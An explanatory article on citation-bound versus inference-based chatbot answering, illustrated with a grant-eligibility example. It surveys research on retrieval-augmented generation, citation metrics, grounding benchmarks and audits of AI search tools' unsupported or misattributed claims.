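# Answering only from cited sources or by independent reasoning: the design choice in chatbots

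## Two ways a chatbot can reach an answer

A chatbot built on a large language model can draw the content of an answer from the model itself or from the text it receives when answering. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts text well, and in the process those numbers come to store a great deal of factual knowledge. Researchers call this parametric knowledge, or memory. The text the model receives is called the context, and it may include the user's question, the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and any supplied documents.

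A chatbot's memory contains nothing newer than its training data, it has gaps, and nobody can inspect it to see where a fact came from. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, writes that context can make up for incomplete and outdated knowledge. She adds that models often ignore context that contradicts what they learned in training (a contradiction called a knowledge conflict).

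The usual way to supply context is retrieval. Before the model writes, software searches a document collection or the web and copies the best-matching passages into the context. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of about 100 words and turned each chunk and each question into a list of numbers, so that a search could find the five or ten chunks closest to the question. The model worked from the question and each of these chunks, and the system weighted the results by how well each chunk matched. Swapping in a different copy of Wikipedia changed what the system could answer, with no retraining.

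This design left the model free to go beyond the passages. On a set of real questions from Google users, the system gave the right answer in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved document contained it. Lewis and colleagues counted this as an advantage over systems that can only copy text from documents, which would have scored zero in those cases. The model could also draw on memory to finish text that began with help from a document. When it wrote the title *The Sun Also Rises*, a retrieved document influenced the start, but the model could apparently complete the rest unaided.

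In citation-bound answering, the model may state only what its retrieved or supplied sources contain, and it cites the passage that supports each claim. If the sources do not suffice, it declines to answer, which researchers call abstention. Developers can tell a model to keep to its sources in one sentence. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of factual-accuracy tests from Google, uses instructions such as "Answer the question using only the information provided in the context." The alternative is independent inference, in which the model reasons from memory, the sources or both to a conclusion that no source states.

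Being good with documents and having a good memory are fairly separate abilities. In the same tests Claude 4.5 Opus answered 30.6% of the memory questions correctly and scored 62.1% on tasks that tied it to a supplied document. Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% and 69.0%. (Both are 2025 models, and newer ones have replaced them.)

Most chatbots that people use mix the two approaches. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave the same 1,000 user prompts to models from four companies. GPT-5.3-chat searched the web for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. The answers that followed a search were also mixed. Depending on the platform and model, 30 to 46% of claims were supported by the citation right after them. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14 to 53% matched pages that the search had returned but the answer didn't cite. At least 15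 to 20% matched nothing the search had found, and Amani and colleagues think these probably came from the model's memory.

### A grant application

Suppose a small charity asks a chatbot whether it can apply for a certain grant. The funder's guide requires applicants to have been registered for at least 24 months at the deadline, 1 February 2027. The public register gives the charity's registration date as 10 March 2025. Both documents are in the chatbot's context, but neither contains a sentence about whether this charity qualifies.

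The chatbot could respond in several ways, each a step further from the wording of the documents:

- It quotes the guide: "Applicants must have at least 24 months of registration at the deadline."
- It paraphrases: "You need two years on the register by 1 February 2027."
- It combines the two documents: "The guide requires 24 months by 1 February 2027. Your charity registered on 10 March 2025."
- It infers: "No. At the deadline you will have 22 months and 22 days."
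- It recalls: "Schemes like this normally want 12 months, so yes."

Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, define a similar scale more exactly. They compare a sentence *u* in an answer with *Q*, the set of quotations cited for it. In a paraphrase, *Q* and *u* carry the same information (*Q* ⇔ *u*). In what they call an entailed generation, the next point on the scale, *Q* implies *u* but *u* need not imply *Q* (*Q* ⇒ *u*). The sentence may omit details and steps of reasoning, but it adds no claim that the quotations don't support. "Abstractive" answers, further along the scale, may include claims with no cited basis.

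One of their test questions has the same form as the grant question. It asks whether the directors of two films come from the same country. The quoted and paraphrased answers both said who directed each film and where the director was from, but not whether the countries were the same. Only the entailed answer addressed that, beginning with "No".

As answers moved along the scale, human raters found them up to 200% more useful, but the share of sentences fully supported by their citations fell by as much as half, and checking a sentence took up to three times as long. Systems that attached sources after writing had the worst citation figures. Answers that stopped at entailment did much better but still took longer to check than quotations.

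### Where the line falls

In its strict form, citation-bound answering does not allow inference. The chatbot may quote the guide, reword it, or put the two dates next to each other, but it may not conclude that the charity fails to qualify, because no source contains that conclusion. When asked a yes-or-no question, it answers "not found". A chatbot that reasons calculates that 10 March 2025 to 1 February 2027 is 22 months and 22 days, which is less than the required 24 months, and answers no. The charity reaches the threshold on 10 March 2027, about five weeks too late.

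Under the strict rule, a chatbot may reply "not found" even when everything needed to answer is on the screen, which seems odd. The rule has a human precedent in Wikipedia's no original research policy. Under that policy, editors may not combine fact A from one source with fact B from another to conclude C, unless a reliable source has already made that argument. The policy exempts routine calculations, such as working out a person's age. Working out how long the charity in the grant question has been on the register is the same kind of calculation. Editors could disagree about whether concluding that the charity therefore does not qualify is still arithmetic or is a new conclusion that needs its own source.

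Researchers who write source-only instructions do not agree on the point either. The prompt in *RefusalBench* (2025), a test of whether models decline to answer when they should, bars outside knowledge but allows "common-sense inference and basic mathematics" on the supplied passages. A chatbot with that prompt ought to answer no. Cheng and colleagues mostly sidestepped the issue, since they told the people writing their document tasks to avoid requests that needed mathematical or logical reasoning. (Developers of commercial chatbots publish rules of their own on how far to defer to sources.)

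A strict chatbot can follow its rule and still give a more useful answer than "not found". It can give the two dates and then state that no document settles the question. *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents* (2026) evaluates a system that answers questions about rules and regulations. In 13 of its 200 questions, the documents likewise support only part of an answer, and a correct response has to separate that part from the rest.

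Questions about rules require reasoning beyond the cited text more often than most, because a rule rarely mentions the person asking. In *Interpretation of Natural Language Rules in Conversational Machine Reading*, Saeidi, Bartolo and colleagues (2018) built a dataset from 948 snippets of rules, including grant descriptions, and observed that such a text contains "a recipe to derive an answer" rather than the answer itself. In their main example, a person working for an employer in Canada asks whether to keep paying UK National Insurance. The rule covers people who work for employers outside the European Economic Area, and only for the first 52 weeks abroad. A good assistant therefore asks how long the person has been away before answering, and a grant chatbot that lacks the registration date should likewise ask for it.

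The example also shows how hard it is to reason from documents alone. The rule does not mention Canada, so to apply it the assistant has to know that Canada is outside the European Economic Area. Even the grant calculation requires a little remembered knowledge, such as how to count calendar months. Inference that uses "only the sources" nearly always uses some ordinary knowledge as well, and the practical question is how much it uses and how safe that is.

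### When a premise is wrong

Suppose the funder has cut the requirement to 18 months, but the old guide is still in the document collection and retrieval returns it. The charity passed 18 months on 10 September 2026, so it qualifies. A chatbot that reasons from the old guide wrongly answers no, citing the guide and the register. A strict chatbot does not answer no, but it also misinforms the charity if it presents the 24-month requirement as the current rule, even though its citation is accurate.

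With the 24-month rule, the error could also come from memory. If retrieval fails to find the guide, or the model does not use it, the model may rely on a 12-month requirement for similar schemes from its training data. Because 22 months is more than 12, it answers yes without a citation. The reasoning is fine, but the 12-month premise comes from another scheme.

In both variations the arithmetic is correct, but the charity has a better chance of catching the mistake if the answer came from the old guide. It can open the guide and perhaps notice the date on the cover, whereas a rule the chatbot recalled comes with no document to check.

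### Truth, support and provenance

People who ask whether a chatbot's answer is "backed by a source" may be asking whether the claim is true, whether the cited passage supports it, or whether the chatbot got it from that passage. The grant case shows that these are separate questions.

Truth depends on the rule in force and the real registration date, whatever the documents contain.

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues set out the standard test for support in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021). A passage *P* supports a statement *s* if an ordinary listener would agree with the sentence "According to *P*, *s*". Their example is the claim that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. The passage gives his birth date, 25 February 1943, and the album's release date, November 1968, but not his age. They still count the claim as supported.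 A harder case is the total running time of the *Lord of the Rings* films. A passage lists three films at 178, 179 and 201 minutes, which add up to 558, but the reader also has to know that those three films make up the trilogy.

By this test the guide and the register together support the answer "no" in the original grant case. So a claim can have full support and still be off limits to a strict citation-bound chatbot, which requires a source to have stated it. Rashkin and colleagues also deliberately leave truth out of the test, and treat the quality of the source as something to measure separately. That is why the old guide can support a false answer. All four combinations turn up in the grant case:

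| | The cited documents support the answer | No cited document supports the answer |
|---|---|---|
| True | The rule is 24 months. "No", citing the current guide and the register. | The rule is now 18 months. "Yes", because the model recalls a 12-month rule. |
| False | The rule is now 18 months. "No", citing the old guide and the register. | The rule is 24 months. "Yes", because the model recalls a 12-month rule. |

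The right-hand column contains the same answer twice, reached for the same bad reason. The answer is true in one row only because the funder happened to relax its rule.

The provenance of a claim is where it came from, either the context or the model's memory, and the answer doesn't show which. Suppose the chatbot answers "No, you need 24 months" and cites the current guide. The claim is true and the guide supports it, but the model may have produced "24 months" from memory of an earlier edition in its training data, then cited the current guide because it agreed. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call such a citation post-rationalised. By their definition, a citation is faithful only if the document was retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. Their example is a chatbot that answers "Berlin" when asked for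 the capital of Germany and cites a page that confirms it. The response looks the same whether the answer came from the page or from memory. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes corroborative attributions, which point to something that supports the claim, from contributive ones, which point to something that helped produce it.

Some research does not distinguish between the two. *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025), a study of how much models rely on their context, counts everything the context implies as knowledge from the context and everything else as memory, so the chatbot that remembered "24 months" would count as having used the guide.

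An experimenter can tell the cases apart by editing the guide in the context to require 20 months and asking again. A model that works from the passage will now answer yes, since 22 months is enough, while a model that works from memory will still apply the 24-month requirement. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) define provenance by this kind of swap. They found that most of the models they tried attached citations to claims from memory about as readily as to claims from the passages.

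A reader whose answer is true and supported by the cited source might reasonably not care whether the chatbot took it from that source or from memory. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, call the citation marker "a promise about provenance", and the charity can see whether that promise was kept when the funder adds a new guide with the 18-month rule to the collection. A chatbot that was answering from the guide changes its answer to yes, while one that was answering from memory may keep telling charities that they need 24 months and cite the new guide for it.

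## How a chatbot is held to its sources

Developers can't simply switch off a model's memory while it answers, because the numbers that store its facts also let it read and write. To hold a chatbot to its sources, they build a series of steps around the model, from searching for documents to checking the final answer. A mistake at one step usually carries through to the end.

### From question to answer

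The process begins with a search query. If the charity from the grant example asks "Can we apply for this?", the question gives a search engine almost nothing to match, so the software has to add the funder's name and perhaps the word "eligibility". Some systems let the model write its own queries as it works. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) tried this with the ChatGPT of the time in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, which introduced ALCE, a benchmark for answers with citations. The citations were worse than with a single search at the start, because the model had trouble writing detailed queries before it had seen any passages. Newer models routinely search more than once, and those that Cheng and colleagues gave a search tool averaged three to five searches per question.

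For each question, Gao and colleagues retrieved the 100 best-matching passages from Wikipedia or the web, each about 100 words long. Only the top five fitted safely into ChatGPT's context, and on one set of ambiguous factual questions those five contained 57% of the answers. A chatbot that answered only from those passages could not have given the rest. Current models can take in far more text, but extra passages don't help every model. Increasing the number of passages from five to 20 raised GPT-4's share of correct short answers from 41% to 44%, while a long-context version of ChatGPT stayed at 36%.

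Next, the chatbot receives an instruction to use only the chosen passages. Vectara, which sells tools for detecting unsupported answers, uses a strict version in its test of summaries: "Do not infer. Do not use your internal knowledge."

Commercial products offer related controls. Microsoft's Copilot Studio, which companies use to build their own chatbots, has a setting that turns off the model's general knowledge. Google's NotebookLM answers from documents the user has chosen. Both limit what the model should draw on. Anthropic's Citations feature makes answers easier to check by letting a developer submit documents with a question and get back an answer that points to particular passages.

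The model then writes its answer, usually adding a citation marker to each sentence as it goes. Gao and colleagues produced this behaviour with an instruction and two worked examples.

A second model can check the answer. A developer who follows Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* sends the tool a candidate answer, texts that might support it and a "citation threshold", which sets how strong the support must be before the tool attaches a citation. If a sentence fails the check, the software can delete it or have the model try again. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one whose sentences were best supported according to their checker. In a sample that people also rated, this raised the share of fully supported sentences from 75% to 84% by the checker's ratings, but only from 75% to 79% by the human ratings, so some of the apparent gain came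 from picking answers that the checker scored too highly.

Finally, a chatbot can abstain. In the experiments of Worledge and colleagues, systems that wrote from retrieved sources abstained on 44 of 300 questions. In about 32 cases the search had failed to find an answer, and in the other 12 or so the model declined even though the answer was there. When the researchers supplied the right documents themselves, the same systems abstained on none of 300. Knowing that most abstentions came from failed searches is useful to a developer, but a user who sees only the refusal can't tell whether the search failed or the model declined to use what it found.

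### Citation recall and precision

ALCE measures citation recall, the share of sentences that their cited passages fully support, and citation precision, the share of citations that help support a sentence.

Gao and colleagues compute them with a model trained to predict whether one text follows from another. The function φ(*P*, *s*) is 1 if the model predicts that sentence *s* follows from text *P*, and 0 otherwise. Let *C* be the passages that *s* cites, joined together.

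- **Recall** for a sentence is 1 if it has at least one citation and φ(*C*, *s*) = 1. Otherwise it is 0. The answer's recall is the average over its sentences.
- **Precision** for a citation *c* is 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and *c* is not irrelevant. A citation is irrelevant if it does not support the sentence alone, φ(*c*, *s*) = 0, and the remaining citations support the sentence without it, φ(*C* without *c*, *s*) = 1. The answer's precision is the average over its citations.

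Here is a five-sentence answer to the charity with six citations, under the original 24-month rule:

| Sentence | Cites | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants need 24 months of registration at the deadline. | Guide | 1 | Guide 1 |
| The deadline is 1 February 2027. | Guide, register | 1 | Guide 1, register 0 |
| Your charity registered on 10 March 2025, so it does not qualify. | Guide, register | 1 | Guide 1, register 1 |
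| The funder often waives the rule for small charities. | Guide | 0 | Guide 0 |
| You will reach 24 months on 10 March 2027. | None | 0 | No citation to score |

Recall is 3/5, or 60%. Precision is 4/6, or 67%.

In the second sentence, the register gets a 0 because it contains nothing about the deadline and the guide alone supports the sentence. The third sentence needs both documents for support, so both count. The fourth sentence is made up and its citation doesn't support it, so it gets a 0 for recall. The fifth is correct and follows from the register, but it also gets a 0 for recall because it has no citation.

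The precision rule can give a citation no credit even when it supports part of a sentence. If the third sentence cited only the register, which gives the registration date but not the rule, the sentence's recall would be 0. That would make the citation's precision 0 as well, and the answer's precision 2/5. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't account for such cases. Worledge and colleagues count a citation as precise if it supports at least one claim in the sentence, which would make the same answer's precision 3/5. Precision figures from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

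Neither number measures the quality of the answer. Gao and colleagues point out that a system could copy the top search result, cite it, and score almost perfectly, so they measure correctness and fluency separately.

### Citing while writing and citing afterwards

Developers first trained models to cite their sources. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) and DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) both used reinforcement learning from human preferences, in which people compare answers and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. WebGPT browsed the web and cited passages from the pages it visited. GopherCite cited short quotations found through Google Search.

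By 2023, some models could cite their sources when instructed to, without special training in citation. ChatGPT reached a citation recall of 74% this way on ALCE's ambiguous factual questions. General training in following instructions made a large difference. LLaMA-13B, which lacked it, reached 11%, while the chat version of its successor, at the same size, reached 38%. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) returned to training models specifically to cite, and used ALCE's measures to evaluate them.

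The alternative is to write first and look for sources afterwards. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer from memory, then used software to attach the closest-matching passage to each sentence. Compared with answers written from passages, citation recall fell from 74% to 27% on the ambiguous factual questions, and from 51% to 16% on "how" and "why" questions from Reddit. But the answers from memory were often at least as correct. On the Reddit questions they contained 19% of the expected points, against 12% for answers written from passages. Reading through the outputs, Gao and colleagues found that irrelevant passages had distracted the model. The answers from memory were often right but didn't resemble any passage the search had returned.

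Those poor results may not be due to citing afterwards, because the model also wrote its answers without the passages. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) comes closer to separating the two effects. It prompted two large models to answer ALCE questions with citations, removed those citations, and had a much smaller model trained to add citations put in its own.

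| Model that wrote the answer | Who cited | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | The same model, while writing | 61.4 | 58.1 | 59.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Small model, afterwards | 54.8 | 65.9 | 59.8 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | The same model, while writing | 62.2 | 62.5 | 62.3 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | Small model, afterwards | 54.3 | 69.5 | 61.0 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, so it is low if either is low. The small model left more sentences without full support but attached fewer useless citations, and the two methods came out about equal overall. Whether the model had the passages while writing seems to matter more than when the citation markers were added, though a marker added later may be post-rationalised.

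### From quotation to free writing

Worledge and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison of quotation with freer writing. They tested seven systems on 480 questions of four kinds: ordinary Google searches, similar searches with a request to explain the answer to a third-grader, questions that need facts from several documents, and requests for medical advice.

One system returned raw excerpts of about 1,000 characters. In the next, GPT-4 joined word-for-word quotations from those excerpts into an answer. The researchers generated each quoted answer ten times and kept the version in which GPT-4 had added the fewest words of its own. GPT-4 then rewrote the quoted answer as a paraphrase, as a shorter entailed answer and as an abstractive answer. The two remaining systems added at least some of their citations after writing the answer. In one, GPT-4 answered without any sources and Google's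 grounding checker found citations for it. The other was the Gemini app with its "Double-check response" feature.

Thirty-one paid raters scored each answer's usefulness from 1 to 3. They judged whether each sentence's citations supported everything in it, while a timer recorded how long they took. They also identified which citations supported at least part of the sentence. To adjust for differences in reading speed, the researchers divided each rater's times by that person's average for quoted answers. In the timed tasks, no rater saw two systems' answers to the same question.

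| System | Sentences fully supported | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted | 90% | 57 |
| Paraphrased | 89% | 60 |
| Entailed | 85% | 33 |
| Abstractive | 76% | 38 |
| GPT-4 with citations added afterwards | 43% | 34 |
| Gemini | 15% | 48 |

The entailed answers seem to offer the best trade-off here. Their support was about five percentage points lower than that of quoted answers, but they were much shorter and raised usefulness more than paraphrasing did. Paraphrasing has little to recommend it on these numbers. Paraphrased answers were no shorter than quoted ones, and raters took over 40% longer to check each sentence, presumably because they had to compare the two wordings. Sentences from GPT-4 with citations added afterwards took the longest to check.

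Gemini's 15% mostly reflects how sparingly the 2024 app cited sources. It never gave more than one citation per sentence, and in 84% of its failures the sentence had no citation at all. When the after-the-fact systems cited something irrelevant, the usual cause was shared vocabulary. For example, GPT-4 correctly described plain English as writing that a wide audience can understand, but the checker attached a page about the International Organization for Standardization's house style, which also mentions being easy to understand.

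Answers that quote their sources can still fail. Asked who plays Jack's mother in the sitcom *30 Rock*, the quoting system answered that "she had a recurring role as Colleen Donaghy". The quotation left out the actor's name, Elaine Stritch, which appeared elsewhere in the sources. Another answer, about property rights in India, quoted a statement word for word from a web page where it was one of the options in a multiple-choice question. An exact quotation guarantees that the words appear in the source, but a reader still has to check their context.

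Raters scored usefulness by their own impression of an answer and did not have to know whether it was true, so a confident answer that added something false could score well. The researchers also built their best systems without regard to speed or cost, and a commercial product might struggle to match their citation figures.

### How well models stay within a document

Some tests replace search with a single document and check whether the model follows an instruction to use nothing else. The best known is FACTS Grounding, part of the suite by Cheng and colleagues. Each task has a document of up to 32,000 tokens (very roughly 24,000 words) and a request that needs a long answer, such as a summary. Two AI judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, mark the answer. It fails if any claim that needs support lacks it. It also fails if it is too vague to be useful. Otherwise, a model asked for reasons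 could do well by writing things like "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue."

In December 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 74.2%, and GPT-5 scored 69.6%. In March 2026 GPT-5.2 led with 76.2%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). Newer models have since replaced all three. The top score was 83.6% when Google DeepMind (2024) launched the first version of the test, but that version used different judges, so the drop does not mean that models got worse.

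One bad claim fails a whole answer, so a score of 76% doesn't mean that 24% of claims are made up. The judges are also not very reliable. On 320 answers that people had rated, the two judges agreed with the human verdict 76% and 72% of the time. A judge that passed every answer would have agreed about 79% of the time, though it would have caught no errors. The test is probably more useful for ranking models whose scores are far apart than for estimating how often any of them strays from a document.

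In Vectara's test, models only have to write short summaries of more than 7,700 articles, and the company's own detection model scores each summary for unsupported content. The lowest failure rate it reported was 3.3%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model. The far more capable Gemini 3 Pro failed 13.6% of the time. Vectara excludes refusals from the failure rate and reports them separately, so that a model's weaknesses are not hidden when it declines the difficult articles.

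### Whether extended reasoning helps

Many current models can reason at length before they answer. Vectara's results suggest that this could make it harder to stay within a source, since several well-known reasoning models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, had failure rates above 10%. But these models differ from Flash-Lite in many other ways, so reasoning may not be the cause. On FACTS Grounding, GPT-5 scored 24 points higher than the older GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length, but o3, also a reasoning model, scored 9 points lower than GPT-4.1.

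Varying the amount of reasoning within one model is more informative. *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025) did this with GPT-5 on how-to articles, scientific papers and tables of results. As the reasoning setting increased, scores on automatic measures of faithfulness to the source fell, while similarity to human-written summaries hardly changed. The same experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave mixed results, so the decline may be particular to GPT-5 or to the way it writes after reasoning for longer.

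The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that reasoning reduced invented claims on the benchmark, but that more reasoning did not necessarily help further. One possible reason is that models that reasoned more wrote longer, more detailed answers, which contained more claims that could be wrong.

Reasoning may also affect which sources a chatbot picks. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT with questions about claims that fact-checkers had already debunked. When GPT-5 used its thinking mode, 86% of the rated sources it cited were credible, compared with 70% when it did not. Thinking mode was used in only 58 of 600 conversations, and the system switched it on automatically, so those conversations may have differed in other ways too.

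The clearest sign that reasoning can harm a model's use of its sources comes from a much simpler task. *RecaLLM* (2026) tested whether models could look up an entry in a dictionary placed in their context, either directly or after solving a maths problem that told them which entry to find. In cases where the model had solved the problem correctly, the researchers stopped it just before the lookup and inserted the right key and the exact words that begin the entry, so it only had to copy the rest. With short contexts, Llama 3.1 8B got it right 40.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% when it looked the entry up without doing any maths first. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and larger ones may cope better. As a remedy, *RecaLLM* proposes making lookup in the context an explicit step within the reasoning.

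## Where citation-bound answers fail

Since early 2025, researchers have audited many of the search assistants that people use and found failures at every stage, from finding a page to deciding whether to answer. These products let the model draw on memory as well as the pages it finds. A strict citation rule would stop claims from going beyond the cited page, if the model obeyed it, but it would not fix a poor search or false information on a page.

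### Missing the right page

In February 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether eight AI search tools could identify news articles from excerpts. The test, reported in CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, used ten articles from each of 20 publishers. Researchers asked each tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results. The tools still answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity got 37% wrong, and Grok 3, then in beta, got 94% wrong.

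Newer versions have replaced these tools, and identifying an excerpt is an unusual request. The test also can't distinguish a tool that never found the article from one that found it and misreported it. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, looked at these two stages separately. They put each of 10,000 questions three times to Reddit Answers, which writes answers from Reddit discussions. The three answers often differed, mainly because the system had retrieved different posts each time. So whether a user gets the right page may depend partly on chance.

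Citation-bound answers can fail when the right page doesn't exist yet. In February 2026 Full Fact, a UK fact-checking charity, began asking Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT about viral claims just before it published its own article on each one, and again afterwards. It recorded 39 major errors in the first five months. Most of the models described an AI-generated picture of a Ryanair cabin window as real, and all of those corrected their answers once the fact check was online. Full Fact also tested an AI-generated image of Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II Moon mission. Grok and one Gemini model used the fact check to correct their answers, but two other Gemini models still called the image real.

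Full Fact doesn't give the total number of questions it asked, so the 39 errors can't be turned into a rate. OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used developer interfaces, which don't behave like the consumer products. Google added that the Gemini models were out of date, and that its website debunked the same claims when the company tried them. But the fact checks were presumably available to Gemini by then, so Google's retest is weak evidence of what users would have been told on the first day.

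### False pages, accurately cited

A false page can support a false answer, as the outdated guide did in the grant example. Full Fact asked one Gemini model whether Prince William had challenged Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, over the city's priorities. The model correctly answered that there were no such reports, but added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs and raised concerns about Khan's policies. That was false, and the links it gave as evidence led to fake news articles. The articles probably contained the claim, so it would have passed a support check, as would a claim taken from a satirical page.

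Unreliable pages make up a small share of the sources chatbots cite, but they appear in a larger share of answers. Vykopal and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat on 100 debunked claims, wording some prompts as a fact-checker might and others as someone who already believed the claim might. Between 0.7% and 2.3% of the rated sources each assistant cited had low credibility. But GPT-5 cited about 20 sources per answer, and 15% of its answers included a disinformation source. Perplexity cited about six per answer, and 3.5% of its answers included one.

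GPT-4o did worst on the war in Ukraine. Across the four assistants, Vykopal and colleagues found about 130 disinformation sources in answers about the war, and roughly three-quarters of them had ties to Russian propaganda outlets such as News Pravda. Qwen Chat rarely cited unreliable sources, but when it did, about 60% of the factual claims in the answer relied on them.

Many other cited pages have middling credibility ratings or none. On claims about local matters, cited pages supported 83% of GPT-5's statements, but pages rated credible supported only 64%. Sources known to be unreliable account for about 3% of its statements, so much of the gap comes from these middling or unrated pages.

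NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tests how often chatbots repeat false claims that are already circulating. In August 2025 the ten chatbots it tested did so 35% of the time, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. NewsGuard attributed this to chatbots now drawing on live web searches, where Russian operations and others sometimes plant material in the results. The test questions were built around falsehoods, so the 35% is not an error rate for everyday use.

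Old pages cause a subtler problem when a chatbot uses them to guess about a newer event. One of Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its ordinary search results, gave 10:30 p.m. as the time the 2026 Oscars would end. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found that none of the cited pages gave an end time for that ceremony. One gave 10:30 for the 2025 ceremony, and another gave the show's usual length as about three and a half hours. The model that checked the claims for the study still counted this one as supported, though only loosely. The 10:30 end time is a reasonable guess, but a reader would take it for the published schedule.

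AI Overviews may not choose better pages than ordinary search does. Xu and colleagues scored the credibility of websites from 0 to 1, and the pages that overviews cited averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for everything on the first page of results. There was almost no difference between the overviews' sources and the first five results, and the single top result was slightly more credible than the overviews' sources. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, compared overviews on health questions with the top five results and found the overviews' sources slightly worse on four of six quality criteria. The two studies are compatible because the overviews' advantage in the first comes from leaving out weak results lower on the page, which many people never read anyway.

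### Claims that go beyond the page

Even with the right page in its context, a model can make claims the page doesn't support. To check for this, Xu and colleagues sent Google 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026, of which 7,583 produced an AI Overview. They used a language model to split the overviews into single factual claims and compare each claim with the text of every page the overview cited.

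Of the 98,020 claims checked, 11.0% lacked support. No cited page mentioned the claim in 7.0% of all claims, a cited page contradicted it in 2.7%, and the cited pages conflicted with each other in 1.4%. For example, one overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, but according to a page it cited, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without going into orbit.

The true share of unsupported claims may be lower than 11%. The researchers couldn't read pages on social media and video sites. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the share would fall to about 5%. Weather pages had often changed by the time the software read them, so a temperature that was right when Google displayed it could count as unsupported.

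Agnoli and colleagues got a much worse result from the same product. In September 2026 they gave Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI test built from realistic health conversations. HallOumi, a model that detects unsupported statements, checked 12,175 statements against their citations and found support for 47.1%. Because HallOumi was stricter than human checkers, the researchers adjusted their estimate to 56.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% to 69%. In one case a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

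A claim can also become broader than its source without adding new facts. Goyal and colleagues found that Reddit Answers used far less first-person singular language than the comments it rewrote. A person's account of what worked for them can then read as general advice.

Research agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports, range from good to very poor. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, August 2025) tested nine search engines and research agents on 303 questions. It considered only statements relevant to the question, and counted one as unsupported if none of the sources the system listed backed it up. For OpenAI's deep research agent, running on GPT-5, 12.5% of these statements were unsupported, compared with 58.9% for GPT-5 with ordinary web search. How a system searches and writes can therefore matter a great deal even when the model is the same.

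Perplexity's research agent came last, with 97.5% of its relevant statements unsupported, but that figure is hard to reconcile with the others reported for it. Its reports averaged about six citations, 58% of them accurate, and about seven relevant statements. Nearly all seven could lack support only if most of the accurate citations belonged to statements that the judge, GPT-5, considered irrelevant. GPT-5's judgments of support had a correlation of only 0.62 with those of human annotators.

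### Why the rates differ

| Study | Questions | What it counted | Which pages could give support | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | Single claims | Any page the overview cited | 11% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Health questions | Statements with a citation | Pages cited for the statement | 53%, or 43% after correction |
| Vykopal and colleagues | Debunked claims | Single factual claims | Cited pages | 14–26%, by assistant |
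| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Debates and expert questions | Relevant statements | Any source the system listed | 12.5–97.5%, by system |

The failure rate looks very different depending on whether one counts claims or overviews. In the trending searches, 11% of claims lacked support, but 58% of overviews contained at least one such claim. An average overview made 13 claims. If each claim had an independent 11% chance of lacking support, about 78% of overviews would contain an unsupported claim, so these claims seem to cluster in some overviews.

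Studies also differ in how they count statements with no citation. In the health study, these made up 20.8% of the overviews' content, and the researchers reported them separately. Counting them as failures, as citation recall does, would lower the supported share from 57% to about 40%.

The difficulty of the questions matters, though perhaps less than expected. Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of claims on health topics, but they checked only 74 overviews. Their figure is almost 40 points above the corrected one from Agnoli and colleagues, who attribute the gap partly to having used harder questions. Yet in Agnoli and colleagues' own data, support fell only from 52% on the simplest questions to 46% on the most complex. HealthBench questions may all be harder than a typical trending search, so this small drop doesn't rule out difficulty as a cause. Some of the gap probably comes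 from the method, because a claim is more likely to count as supported when any page in the overview can support it. The choice of checker also matters. HallOumi marked 54% of the same 100 statements as supported, while people marked 67%.

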